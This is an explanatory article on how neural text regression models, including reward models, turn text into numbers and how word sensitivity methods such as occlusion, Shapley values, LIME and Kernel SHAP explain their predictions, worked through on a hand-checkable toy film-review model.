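# Explaining a neural text regression model with word sensitivity and neuron activations

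## How a network turns text into a number

Text regression predicts a number on a continuous scale from a piece of text, such as a price from a product listing or a grade from an essay. Most models that do this today are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable weights, and they return the number without an explanation. Two families of techniques are meant to explain the prediction. Word sensitivity measures how the prediction changes when someone changes or removes words. Neuron activations are the values that the network's internal units take while it processes the text, and researchers use them to trace the prediction back through the network. Both techniques are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the network turns text into a number.

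*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) defines the task as finding a function ŷ(x) that minimizes the error over a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is its true number. Many models measure this error as the squared difference between the prediction and the true number. *Non-Linear Text Regression with a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Bitvai and Cohn, 2015) uses the absolute difference instead, which gives outliers less weight.

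### A quantity and not a category

A classifier sorts text into categories. A spam filter, for instance, computes a score and labels the message spam if the score is above a threshold, usually zero. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out how much explanations of classifiers depend on that threshold. Because the score is evidence for or against a class, each word can count as evidence for or against it too. Regression has no such threshold. Its output is an amount, usually with a unit, such as a predicted revenue of $12 million, so an explanation has to show how much each word raises or lowers that amount.

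Four uses recur in the research on explaining these models:

- Film revenue: Bitvai and Cohn predicted a film's weekend takings in dollars from critics' reviews.
- Essay grades: Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, predict a score between 0 and 1, map it back to the grading scale and round it to the nearest valid grade.
- Translation quality: Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, predict the score that a human rater would give a machine translation.
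- Reward models: a language model scores a chatbot's reply to a prompt, and developers use the score to train the chatbot.

A higher score can mean a better or a worse translation, depending on the scale. One of the human rating scales that Juraska and colleagues work with runs from 0 to 100, with good translations at the top. Another counts errors, generally adding 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a word that raises that score makes the translation worse. Anyone colouring words red and green by their effect on the score has to check which kind of scale it uses.

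### The parts in order

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's row in a large table of numbers called the embedding table. That row, the token's embedding, represents the token in later steps. Bitvai and Cohn's table covers a vocabulary of 90,000 words. A text of m tokens becomes a grid with m rows, one per token, and as many columns as an embedding has numbers.

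The input tokens often include more than the text being scored. MetricX-25 takes in the source sentence, the translation, sometimes a reference translation, the names of the languages, and a line stating which of the two human rating scales the predicted score should use. A reward model takes in the prompt as well as the reply. Any of this input can affect the number.

A hidden unit, or neuron, is one number computed between input and output, and its value on a given text is its activation. In the simplest case, the unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a nonlinear function. The most common textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z), so negative values become zero and positive values stay the same. Without the nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because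 a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Each word would then add a fixed amount to the output, whatever the other words were.

Networks differ in how they let words interact. In Bitvai and Cohn's network, the lowest hidden units each cover one, two or three neighbouring tokens, so a unit can respond to "not great" as a pair. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention, which updates each token's vector at every layer with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. After a few layers, the vector for "great" may carry a lot of information about the "not" before it. An activation at one word may therefore reflect other words, which is easy to forget when looking at coloured text.

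#### Pooling

Texts differ in length, but the last step of the network takes a fixed number of inputs. Pooling therefore reduces the grid, which has one row per token, to a single row. For example, if a hidden unit takes the values 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.2 on a four-token text, maximum pooling gives 0.9, average pooling gives 0.3, and last-token pooling gives 0.2.

All three methods are in use. Bitvai and Cohn took the maximum, which worked best in their trials, though averages and sums did comparatively well. MetricX-25 takes the average. Alikaniotis, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2016), in *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks*, fed an essay word by word into a recurrent network and used its state at the last word. Last-token pooling is now common in regression models built on left-to-right language models, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only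 the last vector depends on the whole text.

Su and Lease object that averaging can dilute a signal that appears in only one place. For example, if a unit is at 0.9 on one token of a hundred-token text and at zero on the rest, its average is 0.009, while its maximum is still 0.9. They also object that a head that depends on a single output position can't use any information the network failed to carry there. Some recent models combine the two approaches. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) joins the vector at the end of a reply to the average over the reply's tokens at six different layers, which gives 30,720 numbers per reply for the smaller of its two models.

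#### The linear head

The last layer turns the pooled hidden units into the prediction. In the standard case it is a weighted sum plus a constant, known as a linear head:

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Here h₁ to hₖ are the activations, w₁ to wₖ are weights learned in training, and b is a constant. A unit with activation 1.5 and weight −2 lowers the prediction by 3. This is the only place in the network where the prediction is a sum of separate parts, and much of the work on hidden units starts from it. In the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) argues that this makes such models in some respects easier to study than chatbots, because the output to explain is a single number rather than a distribution over some 50,000 possible next words.

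Many heads are not quite linear. Choi and colleagues pass the weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the grade is the sigmoid of the sum rather than the sum itself. *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the head of COMET, a widely used measure of translation quality, as a small network with several layers. Its inputs are the embeddings of the source and the translation, together with their differences and products.

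A head can also return more than one number. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) used a head that outputs 200 quantiles of a product's price. Each quantile is a value that the true price should fall below with a given probability, and they used the median as the estimate. On Amazon listings, the median was off by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for the same language model with a single-number head. Anyone explaining such a model has to choose which of the 200 numbers to explain.

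### Language models that write the number out

A language model can also do regression without a regression head, by writing a number such as "3.5" as text. Su and Lease call this autoregressive decoding. Its weakness is that the usual training treats numbers as strings. If the right answer is 1.0, 0.9 is a much better guess than 0.1, but training treats both only as wrong tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a study of predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones, notes the same weakness, along with newer number representations and training losses that reduce it. A compromise is to average many candidate numbers, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. This accounts for the distance between numbers but takes more computation.

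Which route predicts best is not settled. Su and Lease acknowledge that heads with simple pooling may do worse than averaging over candidates. Their design replaces the pooling with a learned summary, built in several passes over all the tokens, which a linear layer turns into the number. Across six datasets and four language models, this design raised the correlation with the true values by 10.2% relative to the best averaging method. They also say that text-writing models can match or beat heads after training on very large, often proprietary, datasets. The head has a clear advantage for explanation because it produces one differentiable number from a layer with known weights.

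### What a reward model is

Text regression affects the most people through reward models. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the chatbot's replies and training shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. The reward model is a language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by a linear head. The standard method uses only the output at the final token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that this wastes the outputs at all the other tokens, both in training and in use.

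Nobody hands the model a correct score to imitate. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. If the two replies score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is the preferred one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences probable. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than chatbots. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. So do scores of 103 and 101. Only the difference enters the formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, and a reward of 3 on its own therefore has neither a unit nor a fixed zero. That sets reward models apart from the film and essay cases, where the number means something by itself.

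Generative reward models offer an alternative that gives reasons, writing a critique before they judge. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), models that output a single number still dominate two of the main benchmarks, but their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias, while written critiques are easier to interpret but vary more from run to run. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also describes the single number as the standard interface, and criticizes it for combining different kinds of preference. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can get similar scores for completely different reasons.

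Their remedy is one network with five heads, which score accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. The final reward is the average of the five scores, so each head adds exactly a fifth of its score to the total. This breakdown is useful, but it only partly explains the reward. An accuracy score of 3.5 is still a weighted sum over those 30,720 numbers, and the breakdown doesn't show which words produced it.

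### What an explanation can be about

"Why did the model give this number?" can mean several things, and people talk past each other when they leave it vague.

An explanation can cover one prediction or the model in general. Letzgus and colleagues use the usual terms for these, local and global. A producer who wants to know why the model predicted $12 million for one film needs a local explanation, while a studio deciding whether to trust the model at all needs a global one. Many local explanations can be combined into a global one, but a single one is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general, because a nonlinear model can treat the same word differently in different texts.

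An explanation of the network's prediction may use the words in the text or the network's hidden units. Anyone can read the words, but they don't show how the network combined them, which is often the interesting part. Hidden units are closer to the computation, but they have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to before a reader can interpret its activation.

The easiest of these distinctions to miss is the one between sensitivity and share. A purely linear essay grader that deducts 2 points for every spelling mistake has a sensitivity of −2 points per mistake, whatever the essay. The share of the grade that mistakes account for depends on the essay, and is −10 points if there are five mistakes and zero if there are none. Letzgus and colleagues make the same distinction. In a linear model, sensitivity depends only on the weight, whereas a share multiplies the weight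 by how far the input lies from some reference, here an essay free of mistakes. Sensitivity is more useful to a writer deciding what to fix next, and share to someone disputing the grade.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large to verify with pencil and paper, so a toy is useful for seeing what each technique does. The one here rates film reviews in points, on a scale that one can think of as running from 0 to 100. Its weights are made up. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 if a certain word is present in the review and 0 if not: g for "great", s for "superb" and n for "not". It ignores every other word. Two hidden units and a linear head do the rest:

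h1 = max(g, 0.8s)

h2 = max(0, g + n − 1)

y = 50 + 20h1 − 30h2

The unit h1 responds to praise. It takes the larger of two values, as maximum pooling does, so a weaker word of praise adds nothing when a stronger one is present. The unit h2 applies a ReLU to g + n − 1, which is positive only when "great" and "not" are both present, so h2 is a crude detector of negated praise. The head then computes the score as 50 + 20h1 − 30h2.

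Review A is "great superb plot". It has g = 1, s = 1 and n = 0, so h1 = max(1, 0.8) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The rating is 50 + 20 − 0 = 70.

Review B is "not great". It has g = 1, s = 0 and n = 1, so h1 = max(1, 0) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The rating is 50 + 20 − 30 = 40.

| Review | g | s | n | h1 | h2 | Rating y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "great superb plot" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
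| B: "not great" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The praise unit is fully on for both reviews, including the one that pans the film, so the 30-point difference between their scores comes entirely from h2. Word order doesn't affect the toy network's output. "Great, not dull" contains the same two input words as review B, so it also gets 40.

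## Removing one word or phrase at a time

The most direct way to find out how much a word matters to a prediction is to take it out and run the model again. Researchers call this occlusion, or leave-one-out. For a text x and a word or phrase i in it, the score is

sᵢ = ŷ(x) − ŷ(x without i)

The algorithm runs the model on the full text, then removes one phrase, runs the model again, and puts the phrase back before removing the next. Each phrase's score is the prediction for the full text minus the prediction without that phrase, so a positive score means that the phrase raises the prediction and a negative score means that it lowers it. The algorithm needs no access to the model's weights. In regression, the scores are in the same unit as the prediction, such as dollars or grade points.

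Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber applied the same comparison to a network's activations. Their tool removes a word from the input of a sentence-pair classifier and displays how the activations change in every layer. When they removed a noun, the activations changed most for words grammatically tied to it, such as a preposition that refers to it.

On the small film-review model, occlusion gives these scores:

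| Review and rating | Words removed | Rating without them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "great superb plot", 70 | "great" | 66 | +4 |
| A | "superb" | 70 | 0 |
| A | "plot" | 70 | 0 |
| A | "great" and "superb" | 50 | +20 |
| B: "not great", 40 | "great" | 50 | −10 |
| B | "not" | 70 | −30 |
| B | "great" and "not" | 50 | −10 |

In review A, removing "great" lowers the praise unit h1 from 1 to 0.8 and the rating by 4 points. Removing "superb" leaves h1 at 1, so "superb" scores zero. Removing both words lowers the rating by 20 points, although their separate scores add up to only 4. "Plot" also scores zero, but it never affects the rating, whereas removing "superb" once "great" is gone lowers the rating by 16 points.

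In review B, "great" gets a negative score because it adds 20 points through h1 but, together with "not", also switches on h2, which subtracts 30. The scores for "great" and "not" add up to −40, but removing both words changes the rating by only 10 points. An occlusion score therefore measures the effect of one particular deletion, not the word's share of the prediction. Shapley values are one attempt to measure that share, by averaging a word's effect over many combinations of other words.

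### Dollar effects in the box-office model

Bitvai and Cohn applied occlusion to their network for predicting film revenue. They used 1,718 films from an earlier collection by Joshi and colleagues, with 1,147 for training, 317 for tuning and 254 for testing. Each film had metadata such as genre, rating and actors, and about four reviews, which together averaged about 2,800 words. After max pooling, the network has three more layers of ReLU units before the linear head. It has around 4 million weights, plus 27 million numbers in the embedding table, which is large for a training set of about a thousand films.

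The text-only network still predicted revenue well, with a mean error of $6.3 million. Guessing the average revenue for every film gives a mean error of $11.7 million. The best earlier linear model based on the reviews' text was off by $8.0 million using words alone, and by $7.4 million with some added information about review site and grammar. The network was off by $3.9 million using metadata alone, and by $3.4 million using metadata and text together.

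Bitvai and Cohn ran their word analysis on the text-only version of the network, which affects what the scores mean because this version had to infer from the reviews what the metadata would have supplied. For each test film, they set the input for every one-, two- and three-word phrase to zero in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. They treated the three phrase lengths separately, so zeroing the pair "Hong Kong" left "Hong" and "Kong" in place as single words. The score for a pair therefore measures only what the pair adds while its words are still there, not the full effect of removing both words from the review.

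Some of the results, in thousands of dollars:

| Phrase | Lowest | Highest | Average | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sequel" | 20 | 4,400 | 2,300 | 28 |
| "CGI" | 145 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 28 |
| "action" | −7 | 1,500 | 700 | 105 |
| "Hong Kong" | −440 | 40 | −85 | 11 |
| "independent" | −990 | 2 | −320 | 12 |
| "some strong language" | −1,600 | 6 | −520 | 13 |

"Sequel" raised the prediction by $2.3 million on average, and "Hong Kong" lowered it by $85,000. These are effects on the prediction, not on ticket sales. The word "sequel" gives the network information about the kind of film, and even its average effect is well below the network's average error.

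The ranges matter as much as the averages, because the same phrase can push the predictions for two films in opposite directions. "13-year", as in "13-year-old", raised the prediction for the romantic comedy *New in Town* and lowered it for the horror film *Zombieland*. "Functional" had no effect by itself, but "functional at best" lowered the prediction sharply.

The analysis also showed that the network had indirectly learned to recognise review sites. Several strings with large effects were unique to particular sites. The phrase "k /", a mannerism of one reviewer, added $2.2 million on average, "they're" with an unusual apostrophe added $530,000, and a garbled character code also had a high impact. Recognising the site helps because a site's choice of films to review is a clue to revenue. Bitvai and Cohn suggest that because the network could already recognise sites, giving it the site's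 name explicitly cut the error only from $6.3 million to $6.0 million.

### Why most phrases scored zero

About 95% of phrases had no effect on the prediction. These included common sentiment words, and Bitvai and Cohn concluded that text regression is a different problem from sentiment analysis. The network's design suggests another explanation, but this is an inference that they did not test.

With maximum pooling, if a phrase doesn't supply the largest value for any unit, zeroing it doesn't change the prediction, so its score is exactly zero. The reviews for an average test film total 2,605 words, which make about 7,800 phrases of one to three words. A layer of 1,000 pooled units can take its values from at most 1,000 of those phrases, so at least 87% would score zero regardless of their meaning.

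Redundancy would add more zeros. Four critics writing about the same film repeat each other, and if two of them write "hilarious", zeroing one occurrence leaves the maximum unchanged because the other still supplies it. Sentiment words have more substitutes than almost anything else in a review, so one would expect them to score zero even in a network that depends heavily on sentiment. One could check this on the version of the network with average pooling, where every phrase that activates a unit shifts its average, so most of the exact zeros should disappear.

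The weakness also occurs without maximum pooling. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose between fixed answers without writing text. They compared leave-one-out with a faster method of their own by how often each picked out the passages people had marked as evidence. The two methods performed about equally well where removing a single passage could change the model's prediction, but leave-one-out did worse where the document contained the evidence twice.

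### What to put in the gap

Removing a word is unambiguous in the small model, because an input of 0 means that the word is absent. A real network has no input value with that meaning, so the researcher has to choose one to represent absence.

Bitvai and Cohn replaced the word's embedding with zeros. This keeps the text the same length, but no word in the vocabulary has an embedding of all zeros. Deleting the word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. It also shifts the position of every later word and may change how the text is split into tokens, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the text unchanged and blocks attention to the token, so that no other position can use it. A fourth option is to replace the word with a placeholder such as the mask token, which is common in the training inputs of some language models because they were trained to predict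 the words it hides.

The most elaborate option is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced it because blanks gave credit to words that deserved none. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which software normally uses to fill up short texts, lowers that to 0.890, as though the comma carried praise. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Their method tries many substitutes and averages the results, weighting each by how likely it is in that position according to BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. They worked with classifiers, but for regression the same idea gives

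sᵢ = ŷ(x) − Σᵥ p(v | rest of x) · ŷ(x with v in place of i)

where v runs over the candidate words, including the original one.

If the language model gives "not" a probability of 0.2 at its position in review B and neutral words the other 0.8, the average prediction is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64, so "not" scores −24 instead of −30. The more predictable a word is from its context, the more this method shrinks its score, and a fully predictable word scores zero even if the network's prediction depends on it. This is reasonable for measuring the information a word adds, but misleading for finding out which words the network uses.

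On film reviews, the method lowered the scores of neutral words, as Kim and colleagues wanted, to an average of 0.053, against 0.175 with zeros. But the scores also depended on the second model that supplied the substitutes. With standard BERT, "film" and "movie" in one example scored 0.256 and 0.631. After BERT was fine-tuned on film reviews, they scored 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier was the same. Newer language models can rewrite a whole passage, which makes the text more natural but increases the dependence on the second model.

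### The unfamiliar-input objection

Most of these edits produce text unlike the model's training data, and neural networks can behave strangely on such text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this by repeatedly removing the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", while the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged about two words. People scored 32 on the shortened reading-comprehension questions, compared with 81 on the originals.

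The leave-one-out scores were unstable too. In one question, removing a single other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the model. If a network gives the same answer without the word that makes a question answerable, the word's low score accurately reflects a flaw in the model. They fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the remnants, which lengthened the average remnant in reading comprehension from 2.3 to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on normal questions. This doesn't carry over directly to regression, because a head that returns one number can't express uncertainty and will predict a revenue even for a review reduced to the word "did". A head that returns many quantiles, like the one Vedula and colleagues built for prices, could at least learn to spread them out.

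Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) state the objection more carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that, for one fixed model, replacing the word is undoubtedly what changed the prediction, so the score is a true fact about that model. But people take the score to reflect what the model learned from its data. If a model is trained to rate single words and is never trained on the mask token, its output for that token depends largely on its random initial weights and its designers' settings. That arbitrary output then enters the score of every word.

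How much this matters depends on what replaces the removed words. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts and measured how much accuracy two kinds of transformer classifier lost, treating a larger loss as a sign of less familiar input. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the removed words or replaced them with the mask token. On film reviews with BERT, using zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely substitutes regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues.

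The two results are probably compatible. Kim and colleagues replaced one word at a time, and they warn that BERT's predictions get worse when much of the sentence is missing. Fluent substitutes can also change a text's meaning, and then lower accuracy doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. When ordinary occlusion removes one word, the distortion should be smaller than in these tests, but the effect being measured is also smaller.

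#### Training on text with gaps

The most thorough solution is to train the model on texts with missing words. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with most of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on text with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of replacing the removed words almost disappeared. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks between 0% and 100% of the words in half of each batch and reports no loss of performance. However, the models needed up to twice as many passes through the data, or slightly more, and training was unstable on two tasks.

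In regression, another argument for this is that a model that minimizes squared error on such copies ideally learns to predict the average true number for texts that share the remaining words. This average is a sensible meaning for "the prediction without this word".

Retraining produces a different model, so a school that has to justify a grade from last year's essay scorer can't use word scores from the retrained one. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs on text with gaps. On medical classification tasks, this often matched or beat retraining. For a model with one output, the analogous correction would multiply the prediction by one constant and add another. If one word is removed at a time and the multiplier is positive, this could change the size and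 even the sign of the word scores, but not their order.

#### Current language models

The mask token is a good choice for models trained on masked text, but most current chatbots and reward models weren't trained that way. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses a mask token for language models and says this avoids unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes that claim only for its own model, which was trained to predict masked words. It argues that models that write from left to right never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. This seems right, so any filler is a compromise for those models.

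Results for reward models suggest that some fillers for a removed word work much better than others. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) took a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution and estimated how the reward would change if a neutral filler replaced each token. They then trained a language model with rewards weighted towards the influential tokens. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% when the filler was the padding token, 52.5% with the average of all embeddings, 51.4% with zeros, and 50.3% with the marker that ends a chatbot's turn. The end marker did slightly worse than using no word-level scores, which gave 50.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the marker signalling a finished answer, which is part of what the reward model judges.

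That experiment measures how useful the scores are for training, which is only indirect evidence that they are right. Occlusion can also serve the more modest purpose of comparing explanation methods, where the choice of filler may matter less. When *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) switched the filler in its benchmark from zeros to padding, its methods ranked the same against older ones for two of three model families. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing results only when the replacements are identical.

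### The cost in model runs

Removing each word in turn from a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model. Each run is also slower for longer texts, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length. Covering all phrases of one to three words takes about three times as many runs, or about 7,800 for an average film in Bitvai and Cohn's test set and two million for all 254 films. Replacing each word with likely substitutes takes far more runs. Kim and colleagues averaged 791 substitutes per word after discarding the least likely ones, or about 79,000 runs for a 100-word review. A stricter cut-off left 33 per word, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full calculation.

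This is practical for a small network but quickly becomes impractical for a language model with a long input. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. A left-to-right model can reuse its calculations for the text before the removed sentence, which made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice. Removing whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the paragraphs that mattered, saves more. A smaller model can also approximate the large one's scores. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-weight model in the same family. Together, the shortcuts made the process more than 300 times as fast.

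Reusing calculations works just as well for a reward model built on a left-to-right language model, and in principle it doesn't change the scores. The other shortcuts are riskier. If two paragraphs contain the same decisive fact, removing either one has little effect, so the search may discard both before it reaches their sentences. Using a stand-in model requires a smaller, related model trained for the same task, which may not exist for an essay scorer.

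Wu and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by estimating the effect of every replacement from the gradient, the slope of the reward with respect to each embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Cheng and colleagues instead trained a small linear model to predict leave-one-out scores from the attention weights of a single run. It was 33 to 36 times as fast as leave-one-out and agreed better with human-marked evidence on 20 of 24 models. But they designed it to find evidence for the right answer, and it often does so even when the model answers wrongly. It is therefore useful for finding evidence but doubtful as an explanation of why the model gave a particular output.

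In the newest approach, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out values with a guarantee that, for a given error, the number of model evaluations doesn't grow with the length of the text. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of evaluations, and each takes more compute than an ordinary run. The method treats removal as gradual, reducing the attention a word receives until it has faded out. It adjusts the attention to many words at once in random directions, measures how the output responds, and works out each word's separate effect from that. So far they have tried it on a prompt of twelve short passages with a 1-billion-weight model, and they acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster in that case.

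The guarantee also requires the output to change smoothly as words fade out, and the small film-review model doesn't meet that condition. As "great" fades from review A, the rating drops steadily until "great" reaches 0.8. Below that, "superb" determines the rating, which stays at 66. Extending the initial slope would predict a loss of 20 points from removing "great" entirely, but the true loss is 4.

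## Removing words in combination

Removing one word at a time gives misleading scores when words duplicate each other, like "great" and "superb" in review A, or modify each other, like "not" and "great" in review B. Removing words in many combinations addresses this by showing how each word's effect depends on which others are present. Most such methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

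### Averaging over all orders

Imagine starting from an empty review and adding its words in random order, with each word going into its usual place in the text. Each addition changes the prediction by some amount. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the prediction when only the words in S are present, the value for word i in a text of n words is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

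The sum covers every set S that leaves out word i, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

In the small film-review model, an empty review gets 50 points and "plot" never changes the rating, so only two orders matter for each review:

| Review | Order of adding | Change from "great" | Change from the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
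| A | "great", then "superb" | +20 | 0 |
| A | "superb", then "great" | +4 | +16 |
| A | Average (Shapley value) | +12 | +8 |
| B | "great", then "not" | +20 | −30 |
| B | "not", then "great" | −10 | 0 |
| B | Average (Shapley value) | +5 | −15 |

The scores now add up to the difference between the review's rating and the empty review's rating of 50. In review A, 12 + 8 = 20, which raises the rating to 70. In review B, 5 − 15 = −10, which lowers it to 40. Repeated words also get credit. If a review contains "great" three times, removing any one copy doesn't change the rating, but each copy has a Shapley value of 6.7.

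Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list the four rules, or axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the prediction for the full text minus the prediction for the empty one.
- Symmetry: two words that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the prediction gets zero.
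- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

The reward model that Wang and colleagues built averages five heads. Because Shapley values are linear, a word's Shapley value for the final reward is exactly the average of its values for the five heads.

### What two words do together

An interaction measures how much one word changes the effect of another. For words i and j, and a set T of other words that are present, it is

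v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

and the Shapley interaction index averages this over the possible sets T. In the small model the remaining words make no difference, so one calculation is enough. Review A gives 70 − 70 − 66 + 50 = −16, and review B gives 40 − 70 − 50 + 50 = −30.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes a negative interaction as redundancy. That fits review A, where "great" alone adds 20 points and "superb" alone adds 16, but together they add only 20, so 16 points are lost to overlap. In review B, however, "not" has no effect alone and takes off 30 points when "great" is present, so the interaction is negative even though the words don't duplicate each other. A negative sign means only that the combined effect is lower than the sum of the separate effects, so a reader also needs the separate effects to distinguish repetition from negation.

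A Shapley value hides this because it divides each interaction equally among the words involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out. "Great" gets 20 − 8 = 12 in review A and 20 − 15 = 5 in review B. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an index that keeps the parts separate. For review B, it gives +20 for "great", 0 for "not" and −30 for the pair, which still add up to −10. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network without one needs fixing.

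### Estimating the scores from a sample

Computing exact Shapley values for a text of n words requires a prediction for every subset of the words, or 2ⁿ runs of the model. A 20-word review takes about a million runs and a 100-word review takes too many to compute, so in practice people estimate the values.

The simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders, each of which takes n + 1 runs. In review A, a single order gives "great" and "superb" scores of either 20 and 0 or 4 and 16. Both pairs add up to 20, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

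#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, which works for both classifiers and regression models. It fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one text:

1. Make many copies of the text, removing a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the network on every copy and record its prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
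4. Choose a small number of words that best account for the predictions, and fit a weighted sum of those words plus a constant.

The fitted weights are the word scores. LIME's standard version for text treats all copies of a word as one input and removes them together. This solves the problem of exact repeats but not of synonyms.

A LIME score depends on how the third step weights the copies, and no weighting is obviously correct. Suppose LIME uses all four combinations of "great" and "superb" in review A. With equal weights, the scores are 12 and 8 and the constant is 54, so the fitted model gives the full review 74 points instead of 70. If a copy's weight halves with each missing word, the scores fall to 9.3 and 5.3. As the weighting concentrates further on copies close to the original, the scores approach 4 and 0, which are the scores from removing one word at a time.

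#### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights make a linear fit return Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a subset S the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit has to match both exactly. In review A, the fit must therefore start at 50 and reach 70. "Great" alone suggests a score of 20 and "superb" alone suggests 16, which is 16 points too many in total. The best fit takes 8 from each, leaving 12 and 8.

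For longer texts, subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. In a 100-word text, all the one-word subsets together have about 25 times the total weight of all the 50-word subsets. Kernel SHAP fits the scores to a random sample of subsets, and every run of the model helps to estimate every word's score. Sampling orders is less efficient, because each run contributes to the scores of at most two words.

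#### Runs and randomness

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in an example with a random forest. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard SHAP software uses up to 2n + 2,048 samples. The average film in Bitvai and Cohn's test set has 2,605 words of reviews, so if n is the number of words, the limit is 7,258 model runs, or fewer than three per word.

The software chooses subsets at random, so two runs can give different scores. When it fills gaps with values from other examples, it chooses those examples at random too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP explanations with different samples of 100 background examples. For one loan application that the model confidently rejected, the top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account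 status and credit history in the second. The study used tabular data, not text, and a fixed filler such as the mask token would remove the randomness from background examples. The choice of subsets would still be random, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation and check whether the top words stay the same.

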